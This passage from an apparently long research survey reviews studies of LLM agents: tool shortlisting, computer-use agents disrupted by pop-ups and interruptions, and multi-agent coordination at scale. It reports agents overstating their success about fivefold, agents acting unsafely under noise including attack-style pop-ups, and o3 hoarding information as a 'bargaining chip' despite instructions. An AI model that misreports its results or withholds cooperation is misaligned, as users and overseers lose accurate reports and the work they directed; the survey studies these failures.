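Claude chose more accurately from shorter lists, but always showing five tools gave slightly better results overall than the adaptive list, by the equivalent of two requests out of 120. Repantis and colleagues emphasise the 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth. When the tool was on the list, Claude picked it 77% of the time with the adaptive list and 61% of the time with five tools. But the adaptive list included the right tool for only 62% of these requests, so Claude got about 48% of them right, compared with 61% when it always saw five tools. The experiment didn't test Claude with all 370 tools in view, so it can't show whether a shortlist is better than none.

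To judge how long a shortlist should be, Repantis and colleagues compare it with a random one of the same length:

score = log₂(how often the shortlist includes the right tool / how often a random shortlist would)

If one of N tools is right, a random shortlist of K tools includes it K/N of the time. Suppose an agent has 500 tools, and a search produces a shortlist of 5 that includes the right one for 80% of requests. A random shortlist would include it 1% of the time, so the search does 80 times better than chance and scores 6.3, the base-2 logarithm of 80. A shortlist of 100 might include the right tool 95% of the time, but a random one would include it 20% of the time, so the score is only 2.2.

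The score helps identify searches that work only because their lists are long, but it's a poor guide to which list an agent should get. A shortlist of one tool that is right for 10% of requests scores 5.6, far more than the list of 100, even though an agent that sees only that tool will fail on the other 90% of requests.

How well shortlists work also depends on what the search looks for. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) matched tools to requests by meaning, and a shortlist of 3 out of 121 tools included a right one 97.1% of the time. That may be enough for a request that needs one tool. On Li and colleagues' interdependent tasks, the same general approach did much worse than showing every tool. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 55% of tasks with every tool in view, 28% with the 60 that best matched the request and 13% with the best 30. When it could search for more tools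 as it worked, it still succeeded in only 37%. A request to send a message doesn't mention unblocking a contact, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the tool for that.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolMenuBench*, avoided this problem by filtering the tools at every step. Each tool has a record of what it requires and what it changes, and the agent sees only the tools that it can use now and that bring it closer to the goal. For example, it first sees the tool for finding a calendar event and, once it has found the event, the tool for editing it. Across seven models, the success rate was 32.1% with all tools visible and 85.7% with the filter. But the tools and tasks were artificial, and the filter did most of the planning by using accurate records of every tool's requirements and effects. Developers would have to supply or infer those records for real tools.

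Whether models see a shortlist or the full list of tools may matter less for strong models than for smaller ones. *TRACER* (2026) tested how often models picked the right next tool, assuming all earlier steps had gone well. Showing 5 of 128 tools improved accuracy for three of four models, including GPT-5.4, which gained 4.7 points. On a set of banking tasks, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 were 3.4 and 2.1 points more accurate with the full list than with the best shortlist. In the tool-space optimization study, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 35% with 240 tools in view and 54% with about seven selected ones.

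A larger collection of tools also makes the search harder. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), every search method got worse as the collection grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the search found the right tools 65% of the time among 200 tools and 44% among 2,000. The researchers first let the agent request more tools whenever it needed them, but some tasks used up to 23 calls and 900,000 tokens. With 2,000 tools, only 40% of tasks succeeded. Success rose to 90% when the researchers had the agent retry with access to the full collection and then allowed at most two requests for more tools.

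## What do pop-ups and interruptions do to computer-use agents?

A computer-use agent works on a screen that other programs can change at any moment. Cookie banners, incoming calls and slow pages have lowered the success of every agent tested, and also make agents more likely to do something unsafe. But most studies compare a clean screen with a single level of noise, so they can't show how failures increase with the number of interruptions.

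### Where the loop breaks

Most computer-use agents repeat four steps:

1. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing some text.
3. The software carries out the action.
4. The software takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps.

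Some agents also receive the page's underlying code and choose a button by its label instead of its position.

A banner can break the loop at the first step by covering the button the agent needs, and a misleading button can break it at the second. If the page is slow, the layout may shift after the screenshot, so the click lands on something else. The agent can recover from these errors if the model checks the next screenshot carefully, but often it doesn't.

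*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but its click command was in the wrong format, so Mike's chat stayed open. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike.

The record of earlier steps can mislead an agent too. In one *D-GARA* test (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. The agent reopened the app and returned to the search page, then pressed the search button without retyping the term. In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated accidental click opened a menu, and the agent used the menu to save a file it hadn't yet created.

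### 42 kinds of interface noise

The broadest test so far is RealGUINoise, in which Wu and colleagues gave agents 207 everyday tasks, each with a clean and a noisy version. Of these tasks, 172 used saved copies of websites such as Google, Amazon and the BBC, and 35 used open-source Android apps. The researchers describe all 42 kinds of noise as non-adversarial, though a few, such as fake search bars and invisible overlays that intercept clicks, copy deceptive advertising.

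The study tested seven agent frameworks, the software that shows the screen to a model and carries out its actions. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have since surpassed both. Each agent had three attempts at each version of a task, with at most ten steps per attempt.

All seven agents did worse with noise. Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds, fell by between 13.8% and 78.6% in relative terms. Among the five web agents, OpenManus had the smallest drop (13.8%) and WebVoyager the largest (42.9%). Those two ran on the same model, so the difference probably comes from the frameworks. Agents that click screen positions tended to lose less to visual noise than several that choose labelled elements, but the frameworks differ in too many other ways to be sure that the method of clicking is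 the reason.

| Type of noise | What it changes | Relative drop in Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information appears, for example because of a phone call or a notification | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the interface seems to mean, for example through misleading or contradictory text | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds to clicks and typing | 23.1% |
| Visual | How the screen looks, for example because of a cookie banner or tiny text | 16.0% |

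These averages combine very different kinds of noise. Visual noise did the least damage overall, but one visual disturbance, a web page embedded in another, reduced success to zero. The 207 tasks cover 42 kinds of noise, or about five tasks per kind, so the figure for any single kind is rough. The large drop for temporal noise may be partly due to the choice of platform. Phone calls and pop-down notifications both reduced success to zero, but they appeared only in the mobile tests, where one of the two agents did exceptionally badly.

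### Equal clean scores, unequal losses

The two mobile agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, both had a clean Pass@3 of 40.0%. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% and AppAgent to 8.6%. A buyer who saw only the clean scores could not tell which agent handles noise better.

These percentages come from only 35 mobile tasks, though, so the difference is 9 tasks against 3, and some of that gap could be chance. In a larger test that supports the same conclusion, Chen and colleagues ran five models on 152 tasks in Android apps, with and without interruptions such as low-battery warnings and permission requests. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B both solved 69.1% of tasks without interruptions. With interruptions, GPT-4o solved 60.5% and Qwen 46.1%.

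The net drop can hide a lot of variation between runs. GPT-4o solved 105 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them, a loss of 13. But it solved only 70 tasks in both conditions, so with interruptions it failed 35 tasks it solved without them and solved 22 it otherwise failed. Interruptions are unlikely to make a task easier, so most of the gains presumably came from chance differences between runs, and some of the losses probably did too. Repeating each condition several times would help separate the effect of interruptions from chance.

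### Noise lowers safety too

Wu and colleagues also listed the actions and consequences that would be unsafe in each task. A run counts as safe only if it avoids all of them. The researchers used stand-ins for harm, such as a page with a message that the agent had been hijacked, so nobody was at risk.

With noise on the screen, the share of safe runs for Claude's computer-use agent fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, a relative drop of about 20%. Its share of unsafe runs rose fifteenfold, from 1.4% to 21.4%. The other four web agents had smaller relative drops, the smallest being 3.2%. Both mobile agents were safe in every run on clean screens, but with noise, Mobile-Agent-E was safe in 80.0% of runs and AppAgent in 54.3%.

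An agent could get a perfect safety score by giving up at once, but AppAgent did badly on both safety and success. It solved only three noisy tasks, and nearly half of its noisy runs were unsafe, so it often failed by doing the wrong thing rather than just stopping. The safety score also weights all violations equally, so a harmless click on an advertisement could count as much as an unwanted purchase if both were listed as violations.

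Agents are also poor at reporting their own failures. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents overstated their success even on clean websites. In the worst condition, they claimed about five times as many successes as they achieved. A user who relies on the agent's report may not know that anything needs fixing.

### Successful runs take different paths

To compare how an agent works with and without noise, Wu and colleagues count the changes needed to turn its clean run into its noisy one:

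difference = (steps replaced + steps left out + steps added) / steps in the clean run

If a clean run takes five steps, and the noisy run replaces one of them and adds two more to close a banner, the difference is 3/5, or 0.6. Steps count as the same if they have the same effect on the task, even if the agent's wording or reasoning differs.

When both runs succeeded, the average difference was still 0.81. Two clean runs of the same agent would also differ, but probably by less. Successful runs differed by 0.24 when the noise was a shadow behind the text and by 1.60 when it was a pop-up with a tiny close button. An agent's behavior on clean pages is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on cluttered ones, even when it succeeds on both.

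A large difference isn't always bad. Self-Operating Computer, the most successful agent with noise, also had the highest average difference at 1.34. It looks at the screen again before every action, so it may have been correcting its mistakes. AppAgent had the lowest, at 0.79, possibly because its failed runs ended early. Visual noise changed agents' paths the most but reduced their success the least, perhaps because agents usually worked around it.

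### What the scoring leaves out

An agent can run out of steps while dealing with noise. Human testers finished every RealGUINoise task they tried within the ten-step limit, but agents often need more steps. If an agent needs nine steps on a clean page, it has only one left for closing a banner. Some recorded failures may therefore have been runs that needed more steps. But the limit is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because Bai and colleagues allowed 100 steps and pop-ups still lowered their agents' scores by about a fifth.

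Best-of-three scoring also hides inconsistency, so the loss for someone who runs the agent once could be much larger than the drop in Pass@3.

GPT-5.5 judged the RealGUINoise runs from recordings. In a sample, it agreed with human judges on about 94% of success ratings and 97% of safety ratings. But it also powered six of the seven agents, so it may have rated them too highly. That would affect comparisons with Claude's agent more than comparisons between clean and noisy runs of the same agent.

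### Which interruptions are hardest to handle?

Bai and colleagues built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. They tested computer science graduate students and eight models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so an agent gets credit for part of a task.

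| Condition | Average agent score | Relative drop | Average steps by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | – | 7.0 |
| Untidy page code | 50% | 7% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing sometimes fail | 46% | 14% | 10.3 |
| Distorted layout | 46% | 15% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 20% | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% | 42% | 7.8 |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 26% | 51% | 7.7 |

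The students completed every task in every condition. When 35% of actions failed at random, they needed about three extra steps, roughly what retrying the failed actions would take. The agents also had plenty of steps to retry, but they lost about a seventh of their score.

The double-click conditions hurt performance the most, but they change a rule the agent has learned rather than add clutter, so they are closer to a test of unfamiliarity. Agents repeated the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of these runs, and one did so 92 times. Even on clean pages, agents repeated actions this way in 58% of runs.

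Agents handle ordinary pop-ups much better when they can dismiss them. Chen and colleagues tested dialogs with two buttons, such as "Install Now" and "Close", and dialogs with only the more demanding option. Of the tasks it had solved without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% with two buttons and 41% with one. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained specifically to operate phones, fell from 82% to 9%. Closing a window is easy, but to return to the original task after installing an update, the agent has to remember where it was.

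The damage also depends on when in a task the problem occurs. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-using agents with confusing user messages and faulty tool results instead of screen noise. Performance fell by an average of 20.8% in relative terms, and for most models, noise did the most damage in the middle of a task. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious at first and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle it acts on its existing assumptions and readily accepts bad information.

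Failed tool calls did more harm than redundant text, which agents could partly filter out. The 20.8% figure probably overstates the effect of everyday noise. Wang and colleagues generated the noise with another language model and tuned that model's instructions to reduce a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

### Does more noise do more damage?

Sun and colleagues provide the only graded results among these studies. They added nine kinds of disturbance to 369 desktop tasks from OSWorld. For four of them, they also varied the strength:

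- the number of stray icons drawn on the screen
- the number of accidental clicks
- how many times all the windows were minimised
- how far the screenshot was rescaled

In each case, success fell gradually as the disturbance increased. This is consistent with every extra interruption adding some risk, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The test used a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and a version that the researchers had trained further. The original model solved only 24.2% of tasks on a clean desktop, 23.3% with the standard number of icons and 22.5% with an accidental click. With 369 tasks, differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance, so they can't show whether the decline is steady or speeds up.

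Pop-ups had a much larger effect, lowering success to 10.3%. But Sun and colleagues took the pop-ups' design from research on attacks, and the pop-ups include instructions on where to click to continue, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary notifications.

OSWorld-Noisy looks better suited to measuring how reliability changes as interruptions increase. For *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 153 small programs that create interruptions on a desktop. Of these, 45 imitate a second person using the computer, for example by taking notes or browsing folders. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and other background activity, and 9 cause accidental interference with the agent's window, such as partly covering it. The interruptions never touch files that the scoring depends on, and an agent can always recover from them in a few steps.

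Training runs could contain up to five interruptions, but the evaluation used exactly one per task, so the results only compare one interruption with none. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7% of 300 tasks without an interruption and 20.3% with one, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The difference is seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues can also adjust how often pop-ups appear and actions fail, but they tested only one moderate setting. A useful next experiment would run the same tasks with, for example, zero, one, two, four and eight interruptions and score every attempt separately. It would need a stronger agent than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so that the success rate starts high enough for a drop to be measurable.

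### Does practice with interruptions help?

Zhou and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B in two ways. In the first, they searched for successful runs and trained the model to copy them. In the second, the model learned by trial and error. They used each method with and without interruptions, then tested the resulting models on interruptions that none of them had seen in training.

| Training | Clean test | Test with one interruption |
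|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| Copying runs from a clean desktop | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Copying runs, some with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Trial and error on a clean desktop | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Trial and error with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |

Training an agent to imitate runs that included interruptions closed the gap between its scores with and without interruptions. But when interrupted, it completed only two more of the 300 tasks than an agent trained on clean runs. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning the tasks themselves, since success with interruptions rose from 66.3% to 88.4% on the 86 tasks used in training, but only from 1.9% to 5.1% on the other 214.

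Interruptions made trial-and-error training less effective, perhaps because the model had fewer successful runs to learn from. But they seemed to preserve some caution. On a separate test of whether a model refuses when it should, the score fell from 14.8% to 1.9% when the model was trained to copy clean runs, but rose to 16.7% when it was trained to copy runs with interruptions instead.

Sun and colleagues combined training in disturbed environments with an "onlooker", a second model that checks the desktop before the task starts and records what changes. Average success across the nine disturbances rose from 18.1% to 22.3%, and success without disturbances rose from 24.2% to 27.8%. The relative drop in success caused by disturbances therefore shrank from 25% to 20%.

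All of that improvement came from two disturbances, the attack-style pop-ups and a locked screen. When the screen locked, the onlooker reported the problem and the system reset the desktop, so the agent no longer had to deal with it. Across the other seven disturbances, the relative drop was 16% before and 18% after. The agent got better at the tasks in general, but not noticeably better at withstanding ordinary noise.

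## What happens as more LLM agents share one task?

Several LLM agents can divide a task that is too long or too slow for one. But in tests with up to 100 agents, success fell as the groups grew, and on the hardest tasks it reached zero. Small teams have sometimes done much better than a single agent and sometimes much worse, depending largely on whether the work splits into independent parts.

### What dividing a task involves

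Suppose ten agents each hold 100 numbers and have to find the largest of all 1,000. The group has three jobs:

1. **Split the information.** Each agent looks through its own 100 numbers and picks the largest.
2. **Pass messages.** Nine of the agents send their number to the tenth.
3. **Merge the results.** The tenth agent compares the ten numbers and tells the others the answer.

A mistake at any stage can make the answer wrong. A single agent with all 1,000 numbers avoids the first two jobs but has ten times as much to read.

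This task needs little communication, because each agent can reduce its share to one number. Computing a running total takes more, because each agent needs the total from the agents before it in line. To sort the whole list, an agent may need information from every other agent, because any number could belong anywhere. The number of pairs of agents grows roughly with the square of the group's size, as it does with robots in a warehouse, so a group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs.

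### From 2 agents to 100

Liu and colleagues built *Silo-Bench* from ten tasks of each of these three kinds. They tested groups of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, which could send direct messages, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. They ran 1,620 experiments across three openly available models.

Because the data grows with the group, 100 agents have 50 times as much to process as two. The coordination cost allows for this by comparing each group with a single agent that has all the data:

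coordination cost = 1 − (group's success rate / single agent's success rate)

A group's success rate is the share of its agents that submit the right answer. On the hardest tasks, a single agent given the data meant for two agents succeeded 80% of the time, while the pair's success rate was 41%. The pair's rate was therefore about 49% lower than the single agent's (1 − 41/80).

The table gives results for the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, the group's success rate and the coordination cost, all in per cent.

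| Agents | Collecting results (simplest) | Working with neighbours | Reorganising everything (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 / 82 / 15 | 90 / 62 / 31 | 80 / 41 / 49 |
| 10 | 77 / 51 / 33 | 73 / 22 / 70 | 60 / 9 / 85 |
| 50 | 33 / 18 / 46 | 30 / 6 / 80 | 27 / 0 / 100 |
| 100 | 20 / 10 / 50 | 13 / 5 / 62 | 10 / 0 / 100 |

Even two agents succeeded 15% to 49% less often than a single agent. With 50 agents, the gap was 80% to 100% on the two harder kinds of task. But the single agent's success rate also fell as the amount of data grew, from 97% to 20% on the simplest tasks, so much of the decline in the groups' raw success rates comes from the added data.

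The coordination cost is hard to interpret when the single agent rarely succeeds. On the neighbour tasks, the coordination cost fell from 80% to 62% between 50 and 100 agents because the single agent's success rate more than halved. The group's success rate also fell, from 6% to 5%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models. On the simplest tasks, its success rate fell from 85% with two agents to 38% with 50 and 41% with 100. On the hardest, it fell from 36% with two agents to zero with 50 or more.

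The figures for GPT-OSS-120B need some caution because the paper gives two sets that don't match. The success rate for pairs of agents averages 62% in the table but 34% in the paper's overall summary. If the lower figure is right, the average loss from coordination for a pair is about 61% instead of 31%. In both sets, groups do worse as they grow.

The scoring also requires every agent to submit the complete answer, even when that is a long sorted list. This is stricter than many users would need, since one correct copy would usually be enough.

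### Do agents fail to combine what they collect?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but reason poorly about the information they gather. One piece of evidence is a score that gives partial credit for answers. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88% on this score but had a success rate of 62%. Many agents were evidently close to the right answer, although an agent could also get close while missing a few pieces of data.

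The same evidence is much weaker on the hardest tasks. Groups of 50 or more agents never succeeded. The researchers take their partial scores of 8% to 16% as a sign that the agents had obtained some of the information, but a randomly shuffled list of 500 numbers would typically score about 8%. This is because the partial score on these tasks is the longest run of items in the right order, skipping any that are out of place, as a share of the list.

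The logs give a more direct view. In about 300 runs, half of them successful, the researchers looked for three problems, and some runs had more than one:

- **Submitting too early (37% of runs).** In one group of 100, an agent answered after hearing from only 28 others. It submitted 208, and the right answer was 114.
- **Failing to agree (30%).** Another group of 100 produced 12 different answers to the same question, although 86 of its agents agreed.
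- **Calculating wrongly (29%).** Some agents had all the data and still made a mistake, such as submitting 619 instead of 620.

Only the third problem is clearly a case of agents collecting the information but failing to combine it. The most common problem was that agents stopped collecting information too soon. Agents tried to verify their work in over 95% of both successful and failed runs, so these attempts didn't distinguish successes from failures.

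In larger groups, agents also left more of the other members uncontacted. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent about three messages each in groups of two and about 14 each in groups of 100, which is only about one message for every seven other members.

Agents often organised themselves sensibly without being told how. When 20 of them had to find a maximum, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. But on the hardest tasks, groups that centred on one agent did worse, apparently because that agent had too much to process. The best communication method varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts (40%, against 32% with shared files), and GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages (20%, against 14% with broadcasts).

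### When agents can talk only to their neighbours

In a large organisation, nobody talks to everyone. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, tested networks in which each agent could exchange messages only with its immediate neighbours. The agents had five problems to solve:

- choose one leader for the whole network
- agree on a value, 0 or 1
- form pairs, leaving nobody out who could still have a partner
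- join groups so that no two neighbours are in the same group
- pick coordinators so that every link has one at either end, with none to spare

With 4 to 16 agents, the best of ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48%. The researchers used the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash for larger networks. Its success rate fell steadily as networks grew beyond 20 agents, and was close to zero on all five problems at 100 agents.

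A network counts as successful only if its agents' answers fit together perfectly, so its success rate is likely to fall steeply as it grows, even if the agents themselves don't get worse. If each agent independently did its part correctly 95% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a network of 100 only 0.6% of the time. This is the same formula used earlier for independent encounters with pedestrians. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense for choosing a leader, because two leaders may be worse than none, but a network that makes one mistake in forming pairs could still be useful.

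The agents' mistakes weren't independent, though. Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts and found that agents usually accepted what their neighbours told them, including false beliefs about the network. Some agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy without telling anyone. But in some cases an agent noticed that two others had chosen clashing groups and helped them sort it out.

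The problems exist only because the agents form a network, so there is no single-agent baseline. The results show how well agents coordinate at each network size, but not whether a group does better than a single agent.

### Twice as many agents, less work from each

A larger group can do more in total while each member does less. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) simulates an office in which agents complete small tasks that each need four pieces of information. Other agents usually hold the missing pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. Agents lose nothing by sending information, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

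The main tests used ten agents for 20 rounds. The researchers then doubled the number of agents and kept the other settings the same. The last column compares the average number of tasks each agent completed.

| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Change per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | −9% |
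| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | −19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | −13% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | +14% |
| Program that always cooperates | 204 | 400 | −2% |

Seven of the eight models completed more tasks in total, but six completed fewer per agent. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini varied so much between runs that their true changes could be quite different from the measured ones. The per-agent drops for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were much larger than their uncertainty.

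The paper describes a much larger drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2%, but the two figures appear to measure different things. The first is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the information. The second equals the 293 completed tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. Every other model's figure for 20 agents also equals its completed tasks divided by 400. Using completed tasks as a share of the rough maximum for both group sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 80.5% to 73.2%.

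The figures for how often agents answered requests also look odd. For all eight models and the cooperative program, the rate with 20 agents is 85% of the rate with ten, to within rounding. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the task totals are safer to rely on.

To find out why output was so low even with ten agents, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3's output rose from 17% to 95% of the cooperative program's. So o3 could ask for information and complete tasks, but it often didn't send others what they needed. In its private notes, o3 called information a "bargaining chip", even though the simulation had no trading. A sharing bonus worth a tenth of a task nearly tripled o3's output. Giving GPT-5-mini the best policy as three short rules doubled its output.

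In the reverse test, software made all the requests, and output fell from 50% to 17% for o3-mini and from 39% to 19% for GPT-5-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because output should have risen or stayed the same if the only remaining problem was unwillingness to share. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the volume of messages may itself have been a form of clutter.

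### When does a team beat a single agent?

The broadest comparison of small teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, mostly with teams of up to four agents. Besides a single agent, there were four arrangements:

- **Independent:** the agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
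- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator leads the team, but the agents can also talk to one another.

The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change for two of these arrangements.

| Task set | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
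|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Across all the task sets and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%, with individual results ranging from a loss of 70.0% to a gain of 80.8%.

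The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each of which depends on the last. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the object. Only the third agent was needed, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

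Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the work of coordinating stays the same. But decentralised teams improved results by 6% on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The software and command-line results are also imprecise, since each combination covered only 20 tasks and its result could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

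The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict a team's success from the AI model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A much simpler version that used only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but these came from the same six task sets. It predicted success rates poorly on a new kind of task.

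### Does central checking contain errors?

The study's best-known figures concern how errors spread. They estimate, from the agents' logs, the extra work caused by coordination failures. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. This doesn't mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

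The effect on the final result is far smaller. On average, a single agent failed on 53% of tasks, a centralised team on 54%, and an independent team on 63%, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate. The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of work, because independent teams took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

Central checking still seems to help. Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six task sets. In centralised teams, 8% of cases involved an agent overlooking something established earlier, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But debating teams, which had no coordinator, succeeded slightly more often overall than centralised ones (48% against 46%). The benefit may come from having any agent check the work, coordinator or not. The independent teams were also a weak comparison because they didn't even take a vote.

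The statistical model can't show whether error amplification causes failures. Amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66, where values under 0.05 usually count as significant) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its combination with the single agent's score was significant (p = 0.02), which suggests that amplified errors do more harm on tasks a single agent does well, but this result is not significant after correcting for the 19 terms the researchers tested. They also used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six task sets, and with only five arrangements, the model can hardly separate amplification from their other differences.

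The teams' limited token budget may explain some of their failures. Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same total, about 4,800 tokens per task. A single agent took about seven turns, with roughly 670 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team took about 44 turns, with about 110 tokens per turn. This is a fair test for a user who wants the most from a fixed budget, but it doesn't show what a team could do if each member had as many tokens to work with as the single agent.

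It also isn't clear how strictly the fixed token budget was enforced. Centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The claim that teams hit a hard limit at three or four agents also depends on this budget, and it doesn't fit well with a side test of up to nine agents, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

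Comparisons without a fixed budget can instead favor the team. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a team often gets more tool calls or longer documents than the single agent, so an apparent benefit of teamwork may come from extra information. They compared five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 prediction-market questions, giving each the same tools and prompt but letting total computing vary. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Their design deals with the information problem, but they would need many more questions to identify the best arrangement.

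### A theory of when more agents help

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) shows mathematically when extra agents improve a group's answer to a yes-or-no question. Each agent answers the same question and is slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The agents vote in small groups, and each group's majority answer counts as one vote in a group at the next layer.

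Accuracy is easier to follow here as a lead over chance, equal to twice the accuracy minus 1. A coin flip has a lead of 0, an agent that is right 55% of the time has a lead of 0.1, and a perfect agent has a lead of 1. While the lead is small, each layer multiplies it by about

gain = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × v)

Here v is the gain from a vote among independent agents. It is 1.5 for groups of three and about 1.9 for groups of five. ρ measures how much the agents' mistakes overlap. It is 0 when votes are independent and rises towards 1 as agents get closer to always voting the same way. γ measures how reliably messages carry votes, and equals 1 minus twice the chance that a message reverses the vote it carries.

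Liu, Kong and Pei proved that if the gain is above 1, adding layers raises accuracy up to some ceiling. If the gain is 1 or less, every layer lowers accuracy towards 50%. The table applies the formula to groups of three.

| Groups that vote as one | Messages that reverse a vote | Gain per layer | Accuracy after many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.5 | Approaches 100% |
| Half | None | 1.25 | Approaches 100% |
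| None | 12.5% | 1.125 | Levels off at about 88% |
| Half | 12.5% | 0.94 | Sinks towards 50% |

The group can tolerate either problem alone but not both. In the last row, ten layers would take 59,049 agents. If each agent were right 55% of the time, their combined answer would be right less than 53% of the time.

A group that beats one of its own members may still be a poor use of money, because the same budget could make a single agent stronger. Suppose tripling an agent's computing multiplies its lead by 1.3. Adding a layer to groups of three also triples the number of agents, so the group is the better investment only if its gain is above 1.3, ignoring the cost of messages. Only the first row of the table meets this threshold, even though both groups improve as they grow. This fits the pattern that teams help less when a single agent can already do the job well.

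In theory, the best arrangement is to skip the layers and send every report to a single reader, because summaries can lose information but never add any. But a reader with room for 128,000 tokens can take in at most 64 reports of 2,000 tokens each. The proof also assumes that the reader makes perfect use of everything it receives, whereas some of the models in the tool tests did far worse as their input grew. Passing one answer down a chain of agents is even worse, unless they add new evidence along the way. If 5% of messages reverse the answer, one that starts out 90% accurate is only about 74% accurate after five handovers.

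One of the theory's optimistic assumptions is that mistakes are shared only within a group, which is why accuracy in the second row of the table still approaches 100% when half the groups vote as one. If all the agents run on the same model and share a misconception, more votes won't correct it. The paper tests its predictions only in simulations that follow the theory's own assumptions. It also argues that the theory explains the results of Kim and colleagues, but few of the tasks in that study were yes-or-no questions.

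It applies even less directly to *Silo-Bench*, where each agent holds a different part of the data. No other agent can supply what a silent or mistaken one leaves out, so each added agent is another way for the task to fail. When every agent answers the same question, adding agents provides a safeguard because the others can outvote one that is wrong.

### Do newer models coordinate better?

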